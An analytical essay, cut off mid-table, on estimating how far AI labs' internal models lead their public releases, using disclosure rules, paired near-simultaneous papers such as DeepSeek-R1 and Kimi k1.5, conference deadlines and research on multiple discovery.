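People online often estimate that internal models are about six months ahead of released ones. The estimate is about capability, but the evidence for it is largely release delays like GPT-4's. Critics reply that internal models are often ahead only at particular tasks. For example, OpenAI's 2025 mathematics olympiad model achieved a gold-medal score months before the company planned to release anything comparable, but it may have been no better than the public models at everyday work.

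Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, argue that the gap could widen. They say major models already spend months inside the companies before release. As AI gets better at research and programming, a company has more reason to keep its best system for its own staff, because selling access would also speed up its rivals. Google's engineers, for example, had a coding assistant, trained on private company data, that outsiders couldn't use. Delaney and Acharya think companies may never release some important systems.

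This argument from incentives includes examples of internal systems but no measurements of the gap at different times, so it doesn't show that the gap was already growing. Buck and Anders expect competition to shrink the insiders' advantage in the near term. They agree that the advantage could grow later if one company's AI speeds up its research so much that the company no longer fears being overtaken.

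The cases so far don't show which view is right. The delay was seven months for GPT-4 and six weeks for Mythos Preview, which might suggest that delays are shrinking, but after those six weeks Anthropic released only the test results and kept the model from the general public, which is closer to what Delaney and Acharya feared. The capability gap can also widen while the delay stays the same. If companies always release models after three months but start making twice as much progress per month, the public will be twice as far behind in capability.

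### Why the lag of open models is a different measurement

Epoch AI estimated that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. This estimate compares only models that are already public, so it doesn't measure how far labs' private work is ahead of what they have released.

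Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability score. For each day, its researchers take the best open-weight model available and find the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, they count an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scoring. If they require the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months.

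Suppose a company finishes a closed model on 1 January and releases it on 1 May, and an open model matches it on 1 September. Epoch AI's method gives a lag of four months, although the company had the model eight months before the open developers matched it. If the company had kept the model private until 1 July, the measured lag would have fallen to two months, making the company look less far ahead.

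Delaying the closed model might also have delayed the open one. Buck and Anders note that developers probably trained their open models partly on the output of closed models, which they couldn't do until those models were available. They conclude that the capability gap understates how far the open developers' algorithms lag.

Epoch AI says four months may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

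### What disclosure laws would reveal

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

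Officials could learn from the summaries that a company is using a powerful unreleased model and what dangers the company sees in it. The law doesn't require the company to say when it finished the model, how it trained it or what its staff have discovered with it. A new proof or a faster algorithm would probably never appear in a summary. The public won't learn much either, because the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

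Companies must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but by then the model is no longer hidden. Anthropic's own policy goes further by requiring its regular risk reports to cover an internal model if the company judges that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic must also publish a discussion of the risks if it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last report. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. The company said it thought documenting the model was important anyway.

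Delaney and Acharya want the US government to require companies to tell it more about their most capable internal systems, how they use them and how they protect them from theft. They also want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models with the companies' agreement, to start testing earlier in development. Officials could then date internal models much better than they can now, but people outside government would still depend on what the companies chose to publish.

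Even officials may learn about a model late if companies report to them quarterly. If a company started using a model internally the day after it filed a summary, then published its test results as quickly as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, the public would read about the model about seven weeks before the next summary was due.

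## What follows when two teams publish the same result at nearly the same time?

When a company doesn't say when it did a piece of work, a rival's paper can help outsiders date it. Suppose team A publishes a result on 8 June 2026 and team B publishes the same result on 15 June. If the work takes months, B must have started before A's paper came out. How long before depends mostly on how much work B's paper took, and only slightly on the one-week gap between the papers.

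### The latest date B could have started

The argument has three premises:

1. B published a gap *g* after A. Here *g* is one week.
2. The work in B's paper takes at least *m*, the minimum production time. Suppose *m* is 12 weeks.
3. B could not have known of A's result before A published it.

B therefore started on or before 23 March, which is 12 weeks before 15 June and 11 weeks before A published. In general, B started at least *m* − *g* before A published.

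The value of *m* depends on the third premise, even though that premise doesn't appear in the subtraction. Someone who knows which method works can skip the attempts that fail. If a friend at A told B the method in April, B might have needed only five weeks, and could have started as late as 11 May.

B could also have learned something from A's paper during the week between the two publications. For example, A's paper might have included a setting that fixed an instability in B's system, saving B three weeks of searching. In that case, B's work could have taken as little as nine weeks, and the latest possible start moves to 13 April. With a shorter gap, B would have had less time to use anything from A's paper.

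A tiny gap between publications isn't strong evidence of long parallel work. If the work takes 12 weeks, shortening the gap from a week to three hours only moves B's start from 11 weeks before A published to almost 12. If the work takes only two days, a three-hour gap means that B started about two days before A published. So the three-hour gap between the two unclonable-encryption proofs can't establish months of work.

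If *g* is at least as long as *m*, the argument doesn't show that B started before A published. B could have read A's paper on the day it came out and done all the work afterwards.

### What the argument leaves open

B may have started on 23 March or five years earlier. It may also have finished long before it published. For example, a senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper on GPT-3, its 2020 language model, by months, so the model had existed for a long time before the paper came out.

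An outsider who knows of a compulsory delay can add it to *m*. If B's employer holds every paper of this kind for six months after the work is done, B's latest possible start moves from March 2026 to September 2025. But the outsider must be sure that the rule applied to this paper and that the employer didn't waive it when A published.

The calculation also doesn't show when A started. A may have used a quicker method, so its paper needs a separate estimate of *m*. The calculation doesn't show how far along either team is now, either. After finishing the work, B may have moved on to something much better or dropped the subject.

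### The earliest date B could have started

If B's work required an earlier paper, model or dataset, B cannot have started before that trigger was released. Suppose both teams studied the behaviour of an AI model that a third company released on 2 February. B then started between 2 February and 23 March, so its hidden period was between 12 and 19 weeks.

The trigger has to be necessary for the work, which is hard to show because many triggers only encourage people to do it. After a famous result, ten teams may take up a problem that an eleventh has been working on for years, and the eleventh team's paper may look just like the others.

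A company's own researchers and outside testers can use its models before the public can. A model's release date is therefore the earliest that a project prompted by it could have started only if the team had no early access.

Sometimes the two limits contradict each other. If the third company had released its model on 1 May, B would have had to start after 1 May and before 23 March. At least one assumption must then be wrong. The work may take less than 12 weeks, B may have had early access, or B may have done most of the work on another model and added the new one at the end.

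### Estimating the minimum from the paper

An outsider can estimate *m* by listing the steps in B's paper and working out which ones couldn't start until others had finished. A team with enough computers can train ten models at once, so ten three-day training runs may take three days, but it can't test a model before training it.

*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) gives enough detail for a rough calculation. The team worked at Meta and adapted the company's LLaMA language models to read longer texts. They compared their new method with ordinary further training.

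The slowest job was probably one of the comparison runs. They trained a model with 33 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for 10,000 steps on 32 A100 chips. Each step used 64 texts of 8,192 tokens, so the run covered about 5.2 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

6 × 33 billion × 5.2 billion ≈ 10²¹ operations

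An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion such operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, the job took about three days.

The new method needed only 1,000 training steps. *YaRN* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, puts this training at a few billion tokens, orders of magnitude fewer than the models' original training. With enough chips, Meta could have done all the training in the paper in less than a week. The team also had to test the models, prove a theorem about why the method is stable, and write the paper. Two weeks is a plausible minimum for the whole project, though it probably took longer.

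Experiments on people are easier to date. If a team followed its participants for eight weeks, the study took at least eight weeks, however many staff or chips the team had. Recruiting participants and getting approval from an ethics board take more time.

Papers mostly leave out failed attempts, which may have taken up most of the project. An estimate of the project's length based on the published steps will therefore usually be too short. That error is harmless here, because B's real start still falls before the calculated date. An estimate that is too long is worse, because it can lead to the false conclusion that B was at work before it had started.

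### Estimating the minimum from reproductions

Other teams often replicate a result after it becomes public, and the time they take is a second guide to *m*. But the time between the two publications can be very misleading.

OpenAI published GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size, in May 2022, but the project that produced it began only about 17 months after GPT-3 came out. Meta's team took an estimated 78 days to produce the trained model, including 33 days of training, and published about four months after training ended. Few organisations had the chips and engineers to train such a model.

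The 78 days are the better guide. Meta knew that a model of this size would work, could read OpenAI's paper, and used public software for training large models. A team with similar computing power but without that help would probably have taken at least as long. The time the fastest team spent working to reproduce a result is therefore a reasonable value for *m*, unless B had much better equipment.

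Some apparent reproductions began before the original came out. DeepMind's model card dates Gopher to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said that the Gopher team had started building larger language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, although GPT-3 gave the effort an organisational push. An outsider who took the seven months as the time DeepMind needed to copy GPT-3 would miss the work it did before May 2020.

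Reproduction can also be slow because of an easily missed detail. DeepMind introduced the Neural Turing Machine, a neural network with a separate memory, in 2014. Almost four years later, Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, reported that the open-source versions were unstable in training or failed to match the original results. They got their own version to learn three of the original tasks, and found that success depended heavily on the memory's contents at the start of training. The gap doesn't mean that the original work took four years.

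Easy methods spread much faster. By the time Chen and colleagues released their paper, users on Reddit and GitHub had already learned the same trick from a blogger and found that it also seemed to work with a cheaper form of training. Outsiders may therefore reproduce one result within weeks and still be struggling with another years later.

### Memory Networks and Neural Turing Machines

In October 2014, researchers at Facebook and DeepMind each described a neural network that could write information to a separate memory and read it back. Facebook's paper, *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014), was posted on 15 October. Its system stored sentences and searched them to answer questions. To say where the milk was, for example, it had to find one sentence about Joe leaving the milk and another about where Joe had been at the time.

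DeepMind's paper, *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014), followed later that month, so the gap was at most 16 days. The team trained their network to work out simple procedures, such as copying and sorting a list, from examples. They designed two ways for the network to find its place in the memory, by content and by location, and built a set of test problems.

If this took at least eight weeks, and the gap was at most 16 days, DeepMind started at least 40 days before Facebook published, or by 5 September 2014. The eight weeks are a guess, because the slow part was probably inventing a design that worked, and it is hard to tell from a paper how long that takes. If four weeks would have been enough, the 40 days falls to 12.

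There is no firm limit on how old the work could be. Graves and colleagues named several precursors, including a September 2014 machine translation paper by Bahdanau and colleagues, in which a network learned which words of a sentence to focus on. If DeepMind needed that paper, it could not have started before September. The eight-week minimum would then leave only the first five days of September for the start. That is possible, but such a narrow window suggests that one of the assumptions is wrong. The likelier mistake is treating the translation paper as necessary, because Graves had used a similar technique for handwriting in 2013.

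Most of the evidence that the projects were independent comes from outside the two teams. The blog post *Memory Networks Weston et al. 2015* (2016) says they seem "to have been developed independently", but this is a reader's impression. Weston and colleagues added a comparison with DeepMind's system to a later version of their paper, where they said they had submitted their work "just before" DeepMind's. That establishes the order, but not what either team had heard about the other's work.

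The weakest premise is that the teams had the same result. As Weston and colleagues at Facebook pointed out, DeepMind's memory had 128 locations, while theirs held up to 14 million sentences. DeepMind worked on copying, sorting and recall, and Facebook worked on language. Facebook also trained its system using labels that showed which stored sentences supported each answer. The two papers share the idea of a network with a memory it can read and write, but neither team could have produced the other's experiments by making small changes to its own.

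These differences don't change the estimate of when DeepMind started, which depends on the work in DeepMind's paper. They make it a little safer, because Facebook's paper had less that DeepMind could have borrowed in the days before publishing its own. But they are a reason not to treat the two papers as a tie. Facebook's earlier publication doesn't show that it was ahead of DeepMind at teaching networks to sort, or that DeepMind could have answered questions from millions of sentences.

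### Position Interpolation and SuperHOT

The results in the second pair are much more alike. In June 2023 a blogger called kaiokendev, who had been training a model named SuperHOT, described a way to make LLaMA read longer texts. Chen and colleagues published the same idea later that month under the name Position Interpolation.

LLaMA tracks word order by giving each token a position number, and its original training covered texts of up to 2,048 tokens. On longer texts, its predictions become very poor because it wasn't trained on the higher numbers. The blogger and the Meta team both scaled the numbers down to fit the range used in training, which takes about one line of code. To read 8,192 tokens, the model divides each position by four, so token 8,000 gets position 2,000.

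Both sides said they had worked separately. Chen and colleagues wrote that they learned of the "concurrent blogpost" right before their release. On 27 June the blogger added a note to the post saying that Meta had found the same property concurrently, and that the blogger had only just heard. Each side can speak only about what it knew itself, and Meta's statement matters more because the blogger published first.

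The dates add little to these statements. If Meta's work took at least two weeks and the gap was one week, Meta started at least a week before the blogger published. If the gap was three weeks, Meta could have done everything after reading about the trick. The blogger wrote the full explanation because the method was already getting attention, so the gap should start at the first public description of the trick.

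The weakest premise is therefore that the work took longer than the gap between the two publications. Chen and colleagues tested models of four sizes, with up to 65 billion parameters, and extended their context windows to as many as 32,768 tokens, four times as far as the blogger had. This makes a hurried copy less likely, but a company with Meta's computing power could have run those experiments quickly, so the case for independence depends mostly on believing the people involved.

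Either of two earlier developments may have prompted the work. The first is *rotary position embedding*, a way of encoding positions that other researchers published in 2021. Both methods alter it, so in that form neither can be much more than two years old. The second is LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023. That limits the blogger's experiments on it to about four months, but not those of Meta's researchers, who may have had it earlier because their company made it.

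### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

In January 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published language models within about two days of each other. Both companies had trained their models to reason using *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, and Moonshot's paper, *Kimi k1.5* by Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), reached arXiv early on 22 January.

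Two days is far too short to train and test such a model. DeepSeek's researchers describe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how they first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, which reasoned well but wrote poorly and mixed languages. They then took further steps to fix this:

- They collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
- They used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning and keep the language consistent.
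- They had the resulting model write many answers, kept the best ones, and trained it on those together with other material.
- They used reinforcement learning again to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

Most of these steps had to happen in order. For example, the model could not write the answers for the third step until it had finished the second. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, reports that the third step used about 800,000 examples.

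If R1-Zero and the four later steps took a week each, *m* was five weeks and DeepSeek started by 16 December 2024. Moonshot published second, so the argument strictly applies to its model. Its training was different but also had steps that depended on earlier ones. Du and colleagues used a model that reasoned at length to improve one that gave short answers. If Moonshot also needed five weeks, it started by 18 December, 33 days before DeepSeek's release. One week per step is an assumption, and halving it would move both dates to early January.

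These dates are correct as limits but not very informative. Both companies had shown earlier reasoning models in November 2024, so their work on the approach began at least a month before the calculated dates.

The five weeks also leave out the training of DeepSeek-V3, the general language model that DeepSeek turned into R1. DeepSeek would have wanted V3 anyway, so it makes sense to treat it as something the lab already had. Work on R1 could have started before V3's public release in late December, since DeepSeek had the model before releasing it.

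OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, is the obvious trigger for both projects. Du and colleagues compared their model with o1 and claimed to match it. If neither project would have started without o1, each was at most about four months old when it became public, and both companies had caught up with a leading American lab in that time.

The weakest premise is that o1 was necessary for the work. The comparison with o1 shows only that Moonshot was still testing its model after September, and the work could have started earlier. Du and colleagues gave a different reason for it, which was that ordinary training was running short of text and reinforcement learning offered another way to improve a model. They also wrote that earlier published attempts had not produced competitive results, so other researchers had already been trying the approach. A company that started because of the Q\* reports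 of November 2023 would have been working for up to 14 months by January 2025, and one that started for its own reasons could have been working for longer.

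## What besides long parallel work makes papers appear together?

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published within about two days of each other, but they may have finished their work at different times. A conference deadline, a public contest or a rival's announcement can lead two teams to publish in the same week. Teams also talk to each other, so they may agree on a date, or one may learn enough from the other to finish its own work sooner.

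### Shared deadlines

The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) takes submissions once a year. Two teams that got the same result, one in June and the other in early November, would both submit in mid-November. If both then posted their manuscripts online, an outsider would see two papers in one week from projects that ended five months apart.

Deadlines visibly affected research into image captioning, which means getting a computer to describe a photograph in a sentence. At least seven teams posted papers about it on arXiv in the autumn of 2014. CVPR's *Author Guidelines* set the deadline at 14 November and let authors post their manuscripts on arXiv.

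| Team | First arXiv version (2014) | Days from the CVPR deadline | At CVPR 2015? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu and UCLA | 4 October | 41 before | No |
| Toronto | 10 November | 4 before | No |
| Google | 17 November | 3 after | Yes |
| Berkeley and partners | 17 November | 3 after | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18 November | 4 after | Yes |
| Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft | 20 November | 6 after | Yes |
| Stanford | 7 December | 23 after | Yes |

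Four of the seven papers came out in the four days from 17 to 20 November. If all seven had come out on random days among the 65 in the table, the expected number in those four days would be less than 0.5.

The CVPR deadline helps explain why papers appeared together that week, but it wasn't why seven teams were working on captions that autumn, and two of them didn't publish there. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), a later captioning paper, traces many of these methods to advances in machine translation earlier in 2014, because describing an image is a bit like translating it into a sentence. The teams also had new data. In *Show and Tell*, the Google paper, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) tested their system on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs that had just come out. In a second paper called *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) looked back on a "surge of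 interest" in the task.

These triggers didn't reach everyone at once. Oriol Vinyals had co-written one of the translation papers, so Google's team could have started on captions before its rivals read about the method.

An outsider can test for a deadline effect by counting papers on unrelated subjects. *Authors and titles for November 2014* (2014), arXiv's listing, has 145 computer-vision papers, or about five a day. If the deadline caused the bunching, papers on face recognition and medical scans should also become more common after 14 November. The teams were probably reacting to one another if only the captioning papers increased.

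The 2022 papers on text-to-video systems, which generate a short video from a written description, fit their deadline less well. ICLR (2022) asked for full papers by 28 September. Meta posted *Make-A-Video* (2022) on arXiv the next day, and Google posted both *Phenaki* (2022) and a paper on its Imagen Video system on 5 October.

Meta's Make-A-Video and Google's Phenaki both appeared at ICLR, so both manuscripts existed by the conference deadline. The deadline accounts for Meta's date, but not for Google's week of delay or for Imagen Video, which wasn't an ICLR paper. Google may have been responding to Meta, or may have needed another week to approve the release. Google chose the date of both October papers, so together they count as only one coincidence with Meta's paper.

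### Outside events

Some results can't exist before a particular day. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad took place on 15 and 16 July, and no AI system could have a score on its problems before then. OpenAI announced its gold-medal score on 19 July and Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July. The two-day gap is therefore almost no evidence of which company started first.

Alexander Wei, a researcher on OpenAI's team, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the ideas had begun to come together "maybe six months ago". A core team of three prepared for the contest in only a couple of months, using models and software that many colleagues had built. So the work took about two months, six months or longer, depending on where one starts counting.

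The same interview suggests that the ability itself was very new. About two months before the contest, Noam Brown, another member of the team, was willing to bet on a gold medal, but a colleague told him there was no chance. Sheryl Hsu, the third member, recalled that the model still had to improve quite a bit a month or two beforehand. These are memories, and a story about three people and a short sprint flatters the people telling it. But if they are roughly right, an outsider who assumed that OpenAI had kept a gold-medal model private for a year would have been badly wrong.

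The contest may also have made the models look more alike than they were. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that both models solved the same five of the six problems. Those five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any they had solved, so two models of quite different strength could easily have got the same score.

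Google chose when to announce its Math Olympiad result partly in response to OpenAI. Of the two, only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Official entrants had to wait before announcing, though TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* gives conflicting accounts of whether the wait was a week or ten days. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025) says Google had planned to announce on the agreed date but did so earlier after OpenAI's post. Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, kept to its original date of 28 July. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Google and Harmonic might have announced on the same day simply because the organisers had asked them to wait.

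It is hard to say how long each model then stayed unreleased. On 1 August 2025, eleven days after its announcement, Google released a faster version to paying subscribers, but in Google's own tests it reached only bronze-medal standard on the same problems. Google gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians. Brown said OpenAI wanted to let mathematicians use its model and to build the techniques into its other models, which would take "a little bit more time". If the techniques reached the public inside later models, there may be no single release date.

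An outsider can recognise this kind of coincidence by asking whether either team could have announced the same result a week earlier, which neither could have done in July 2025.

### Response releases

A team with a nearly finished result can use an extra week to run another experiment or explain its method better, at some risk that a rival will publish first. Once a rival does publish, each day of delay makes it harder to convince readers that the team did the work independently, so the team releases what it has.

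Suppose team A publishes on 8 June. Team B had planned to publish on 31 August, but A's paper prompts it to post its own on 11 June. An outsider sees a gap of three days, when it would otherwise have been 84. The three-day gap reflects how quickly B could tidy up its manuscript rather than how close the two projects were.

B's paper may show signs of this, such as lacking the usual comparisons or testing the method on one small model where the text leads readers to expect several. The second arXiv version is often more useful than the first, because it shows what B still wanted to do. If version 2 adds experiments that would take six weeks, B was probably at least six weeks from finishing the paper it had planned when it posted version 1, unless it ran some of the experiments in parallel.

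Rough papers also have other causes. A team rushing to meet a conference deadline leaves out the same experiments. *The survival of scientific stylization* (Shu and Pan, 2023) cites evidence that competition for priority may harm research quality. That pressure affects the team that publishes first as well as the one that responds.

A note about "concurrent work" shows that B knew of A's paper by the time it posted its own, but not when B found out. If B mentions A's paper in a sentence but never compares the two methods, B probably learned of it late, as the Meta team behind Position Interpolation said it had. However, some authors call work concurrent because of a reviewing rule. ICLR's 2022 reviewer guide counted papers published in the four months before the deadline as contemporaneous, and didn't require authors to compare their work with them. A team could have read a rival's paper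 in June, learned from it, and still called it concurrent in September.

### The launches of 5 February 2026

Companies also time product launches, and their motives are even harder to establish. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) says the launches were within minutes of each other. IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI* says they were within an hour, and that Anthropic went first.

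OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* says OpenAI "timed" its announcement to coincide with Anthropic's, but the closeness of the launches can't establish intent. To time it deliberately, OpenAI would have had to learn of Anthropic's plans or have its own launch ready and react within the hour. Both are plausible. But both companies were also advertising around the Super Bowl, which was three days later, so each had a reason to launch something new that week whatever the other did.

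OpenAI certainly didn't build its model in response to Anthropic's launch. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* that its staff used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) has the same date as the launch, and it reports too many tests to have been run and written up in an hour. At most, OpenAI could have moved the launch date of a finished product.

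There are some signs of haste at Anthropic. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who noted that the company had used the model to debug its own evaluation software "given the time pressure". Another commentary titled *Claude Opus 4.6*, on the forum LessWrong, complains that outside testers got only days. Five days after the launch, Anthropic corrected one test score by a tenth of a percentage point and published a separate report on sabotage risks. But Anthropic launched first, so it can't have been answering OpenAI's announcement. It may have been trying to get ahead of one it expected, or it may just have had a tight schedule.

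Companies that release models often will sometimes release them close together by chance. According to the LessWrong commentary, Anthropic releases a model every month or two. If Anthropic and OpenAI each released one every 45 days on average, at random times, about a third of one company's releases would fall within a week of one of the other's. So it is not surprising that GPT-5.5 arrived a week after Anthropic's latest model, as Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports.

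Same-day launches are harder to put down to chance, because Anthropic and OpenAI have produced two pairs in under eight months. There are about 32 working days in 45 days, so a given release would have a 3% chance of landing on the same day as a rival's, and the two companies would produce such a pair by chance about once every four years. The second pair came in September 2026, and Riley (2026) describes it as a response by OpenAI in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters with two cheaper GPT-6*. Still, companies release many minor models, and counting those would turn up more coincidences. The calculation also can't distinguish a company that reacts to its rival from two companies that both like to launch in the same weeks.

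### Agreements between teams

Two teams that learn of each other's work can agree on when to publish. They may merge their papers, as the two teams that solved the unclonable-encryption problem considered doing, or ask a journal to publish them back to back. Lyell and Hooker arranged a joint presentation of Darwin's and Wallace's work in 1858, though they didn't ask Wallace first. The faster team usually has to wait, so the shared date shows only when the slower team was ready.

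Such agreements often leave traces. A shared *received* date on two papers in one issue is unlikely to be a coincidence, particularly if each cites the other as a companion paper. The teams may also thank each other in the acknowledgements.

Some journals reduce the need to hurry or to bargain. *PLOS Biology* has said since 2018 that it will still consider a scooped team's paper if the team submits it within six months of the rival's publication. Such a policy can lengthen the gap between rival papers. Two teams might finish in the same week but publish five months apart because the second took time to do its experiments properly. An outsider who looks only for papers that appear within days of each other would miss this pair.

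### What teams learn about each other

Reviewers are an obvious way for unpublished ideas to pass between labs. CVPR required its 2015 reviewers to keep manuscripts secret, but it also tried to send each manuscript to the best possible reviewers, who were likely to include people working on the same problem. It excluded reviewers from an author's own institution but not rivals elsewhere. A reviewer can follow the secrecy rules and still drop an approach that the manuscript has shown to be a dead end.

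Authors were much freer than reviewers to discuss work under review. CVPR told them they had no duty to keep it confidential and could present it at a departmental seminar. The review period ran for 108 days, from 14 November 2014 to 2 March 2015, so a team could have described its method to competitors at a seminar in December, months before the paper appeared in the proceedings.

People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Wei and Brown both worked on CICERO, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy, before they worked on OpenAI's olympiad model. Former employees may be legally barred from sharing a company's secrets, but they still remember which ideas worked.

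People outside the labs hear gossip and the results of private tests. Brown told his interviewers that a mathematics professor at Stanford had been sending him the same problem each time a new reasoning model came out. The olympiad model also failed to solve it, he said, but at least recognised that it had failed. The professor therefore knew something about an unreleased model that would have interested its maker's competitors.

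Products can also reveal upcoming launches. 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report from 2 November, describes two apparent leaks in one weekend. One user's bill for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, listed a model called GPT-6.2 Astra, and someone found the name Claude Mythos 5.5 in Anthropic's source code. The report is unconfirmed, and even if it is accurate, a name on a bill would have helped a rival time a launch but not build the model.

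How much a leak matters depends on what it contains. If B hears only that A is working on a problem, B may start sooner or work harder, but it still has to find the solution. News that A has succeeded is more useful, because B then knows the problem can be solved and can put more people on it. If B hears how A did it, B can skip most of the search.

Outsiders can look for signs that ideas passed between the research groups, such as shared co-authors, recent changes of employer and seminar schedules. Finding none is only weak evidence that the groups worked independently, because researchers can also share ideas in private conversations that leave no record.

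### When does the latest possible start still hold?

A shared deadline slightly improves the estimate of the second team's latest possible start, because an outsider can count back the minimum production time from the deadline instead of from publication. The Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft captioning paper reached arXiv on 20 November 2014. If the work took at least eight weeks, it started no later than 25 September counting back from that date, or 19 September counting back from the CVPR deadline. The earlier date is valid only if the team didn't add the important results between submitting the paper and posting it.

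The calculation also works when an outside event determines the timing, provided that the outsider counts the time needed to build the system, not just the nine hours over two days that the olympiad took. If building a gold-medal system took at least two months, Google had started by 15 May 2025, two months before the contest. Google moved its announcement from late July to 21 July, but that doesn't affect the estimate, which counts back from the contest.

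With a response release, the outsider must estimate the minimum time the work took from the first version alone. Suppose B's hurried paper of 11 June contains at least seven weeks of work and its second version contains twelve. Counting back seven weeks from 11 June shows that B started by 23 April. Someone who read only the second version would count back twelve weeks and conclude that B had started by 19 March, which could be wrong.

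An agreement between the teams is a bigger problem, because they have been in contact before publishing, perhaps for months, and may have exchanged methods. The safe course is to count back from a document that B wrote before the contact began, such as Darwin's 1844 essay.

Leaked knowledge can invalidate the calculation. A partial remedy is to take the minimum time from the fastest reproduction, such as Meta's estimated 78 days for OPT-175B. For similar work by a similarly equipped team, the resulting date should hold even if someone had told that team the method, because Meta knew it too. But if the leak included A's code, trained model or finished proof, B may have needed only a few days to write a paper, and could have started after A finished.

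## What do research races with recorded dates show?

When two AI teams publish at about the same time, outsiders usually can't check what each had finished beforehand, because only the teams have the records. Researchers who study science have better evidence from surveys of scientists, counts of duplicate papers and patents, and, in one field of biology, a register that recorded dates for thousands of projects before they were published.

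### Lists of multiple discoveries

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 *multiple discoveries*, meaning discoveries that two or more people made independently. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives famous examples, such as calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed nearly simultaneous patent applications. The sociologist Robert Merton later collected examples of his own. He argued in the early 1960s that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem.

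Critics replied that many of the listed discoveries weren't the same, as Bikard (2013) recounts in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*. The economist Jacob Schmookler pointed out in 1966 that the several people who invented an electric telegraph had built different machines. Facebook's Memory Networks and DeepMind's Neural Turing Machine could easily be listed together as "the neural network with a memory", although the two teams built different systems for different tasks.

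Discoveries made years apart can also count as simultaneous. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied the conservation of energy as a simultaneous discovery, though the experiments and ideas behind it appeared between about 1830 and 1850. An entry on a list of simultaneous discoveries therefore doesn't mean that one discoverer was already at work when the other published.

Even a perfect list couldn't show how common duplication is, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Nobody could work out how often twins are born from a list of 150 pairs of twins. (Some writers, such as the historian Derek de Solla Price, compared the lists with a simple probability model instead.)

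### How often do teams duplicate each other's work?

To get a rate, a researcher has to count the projects that nobody duplicated as well. Clancy brings together several attempts to do this.

Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966. Of those who answered, 63% said they had been scooped at least once in their careers, and 16% more than once. These figures cover whole careers, so they are a poor guide to the risk on a single project, but 1.2% said their current work had already been scooped. Clancy assumes that respondents were halfway through their projects on average, and doubles this to about 2.5% per project. That is compatible with the 63% figure, since a scientist who ran a 2.5% risk on each of 40 projects would have a 64% chance of being scooped at least once.

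Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for new technical words in papers on evolutionary medicine. They counted a word as a duplicate if two or more papers introduced it in the same year, and they ignored words that never appeared in a later year. Most of these words came from other fields, so a duplicate usually meant that two papers used the same borrowed idea. Clancy thinks the resulting rate of duplicates is too high, because one author may have written both papers.

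When two teams make the same discovery, later authors tend to credit both by citing their papers side by side in the same brackets. In his thesis, Bikard used such citations to find 578 simultaneous discoveries by 1,246 teams, and by 2020 he had a set of 10,927 pairs of papers.

Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else had applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened an *interference*, a proceeding to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014.

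The table compares these rates with one from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. That rate comes from *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025).

| Evidence | What counts as duplication | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
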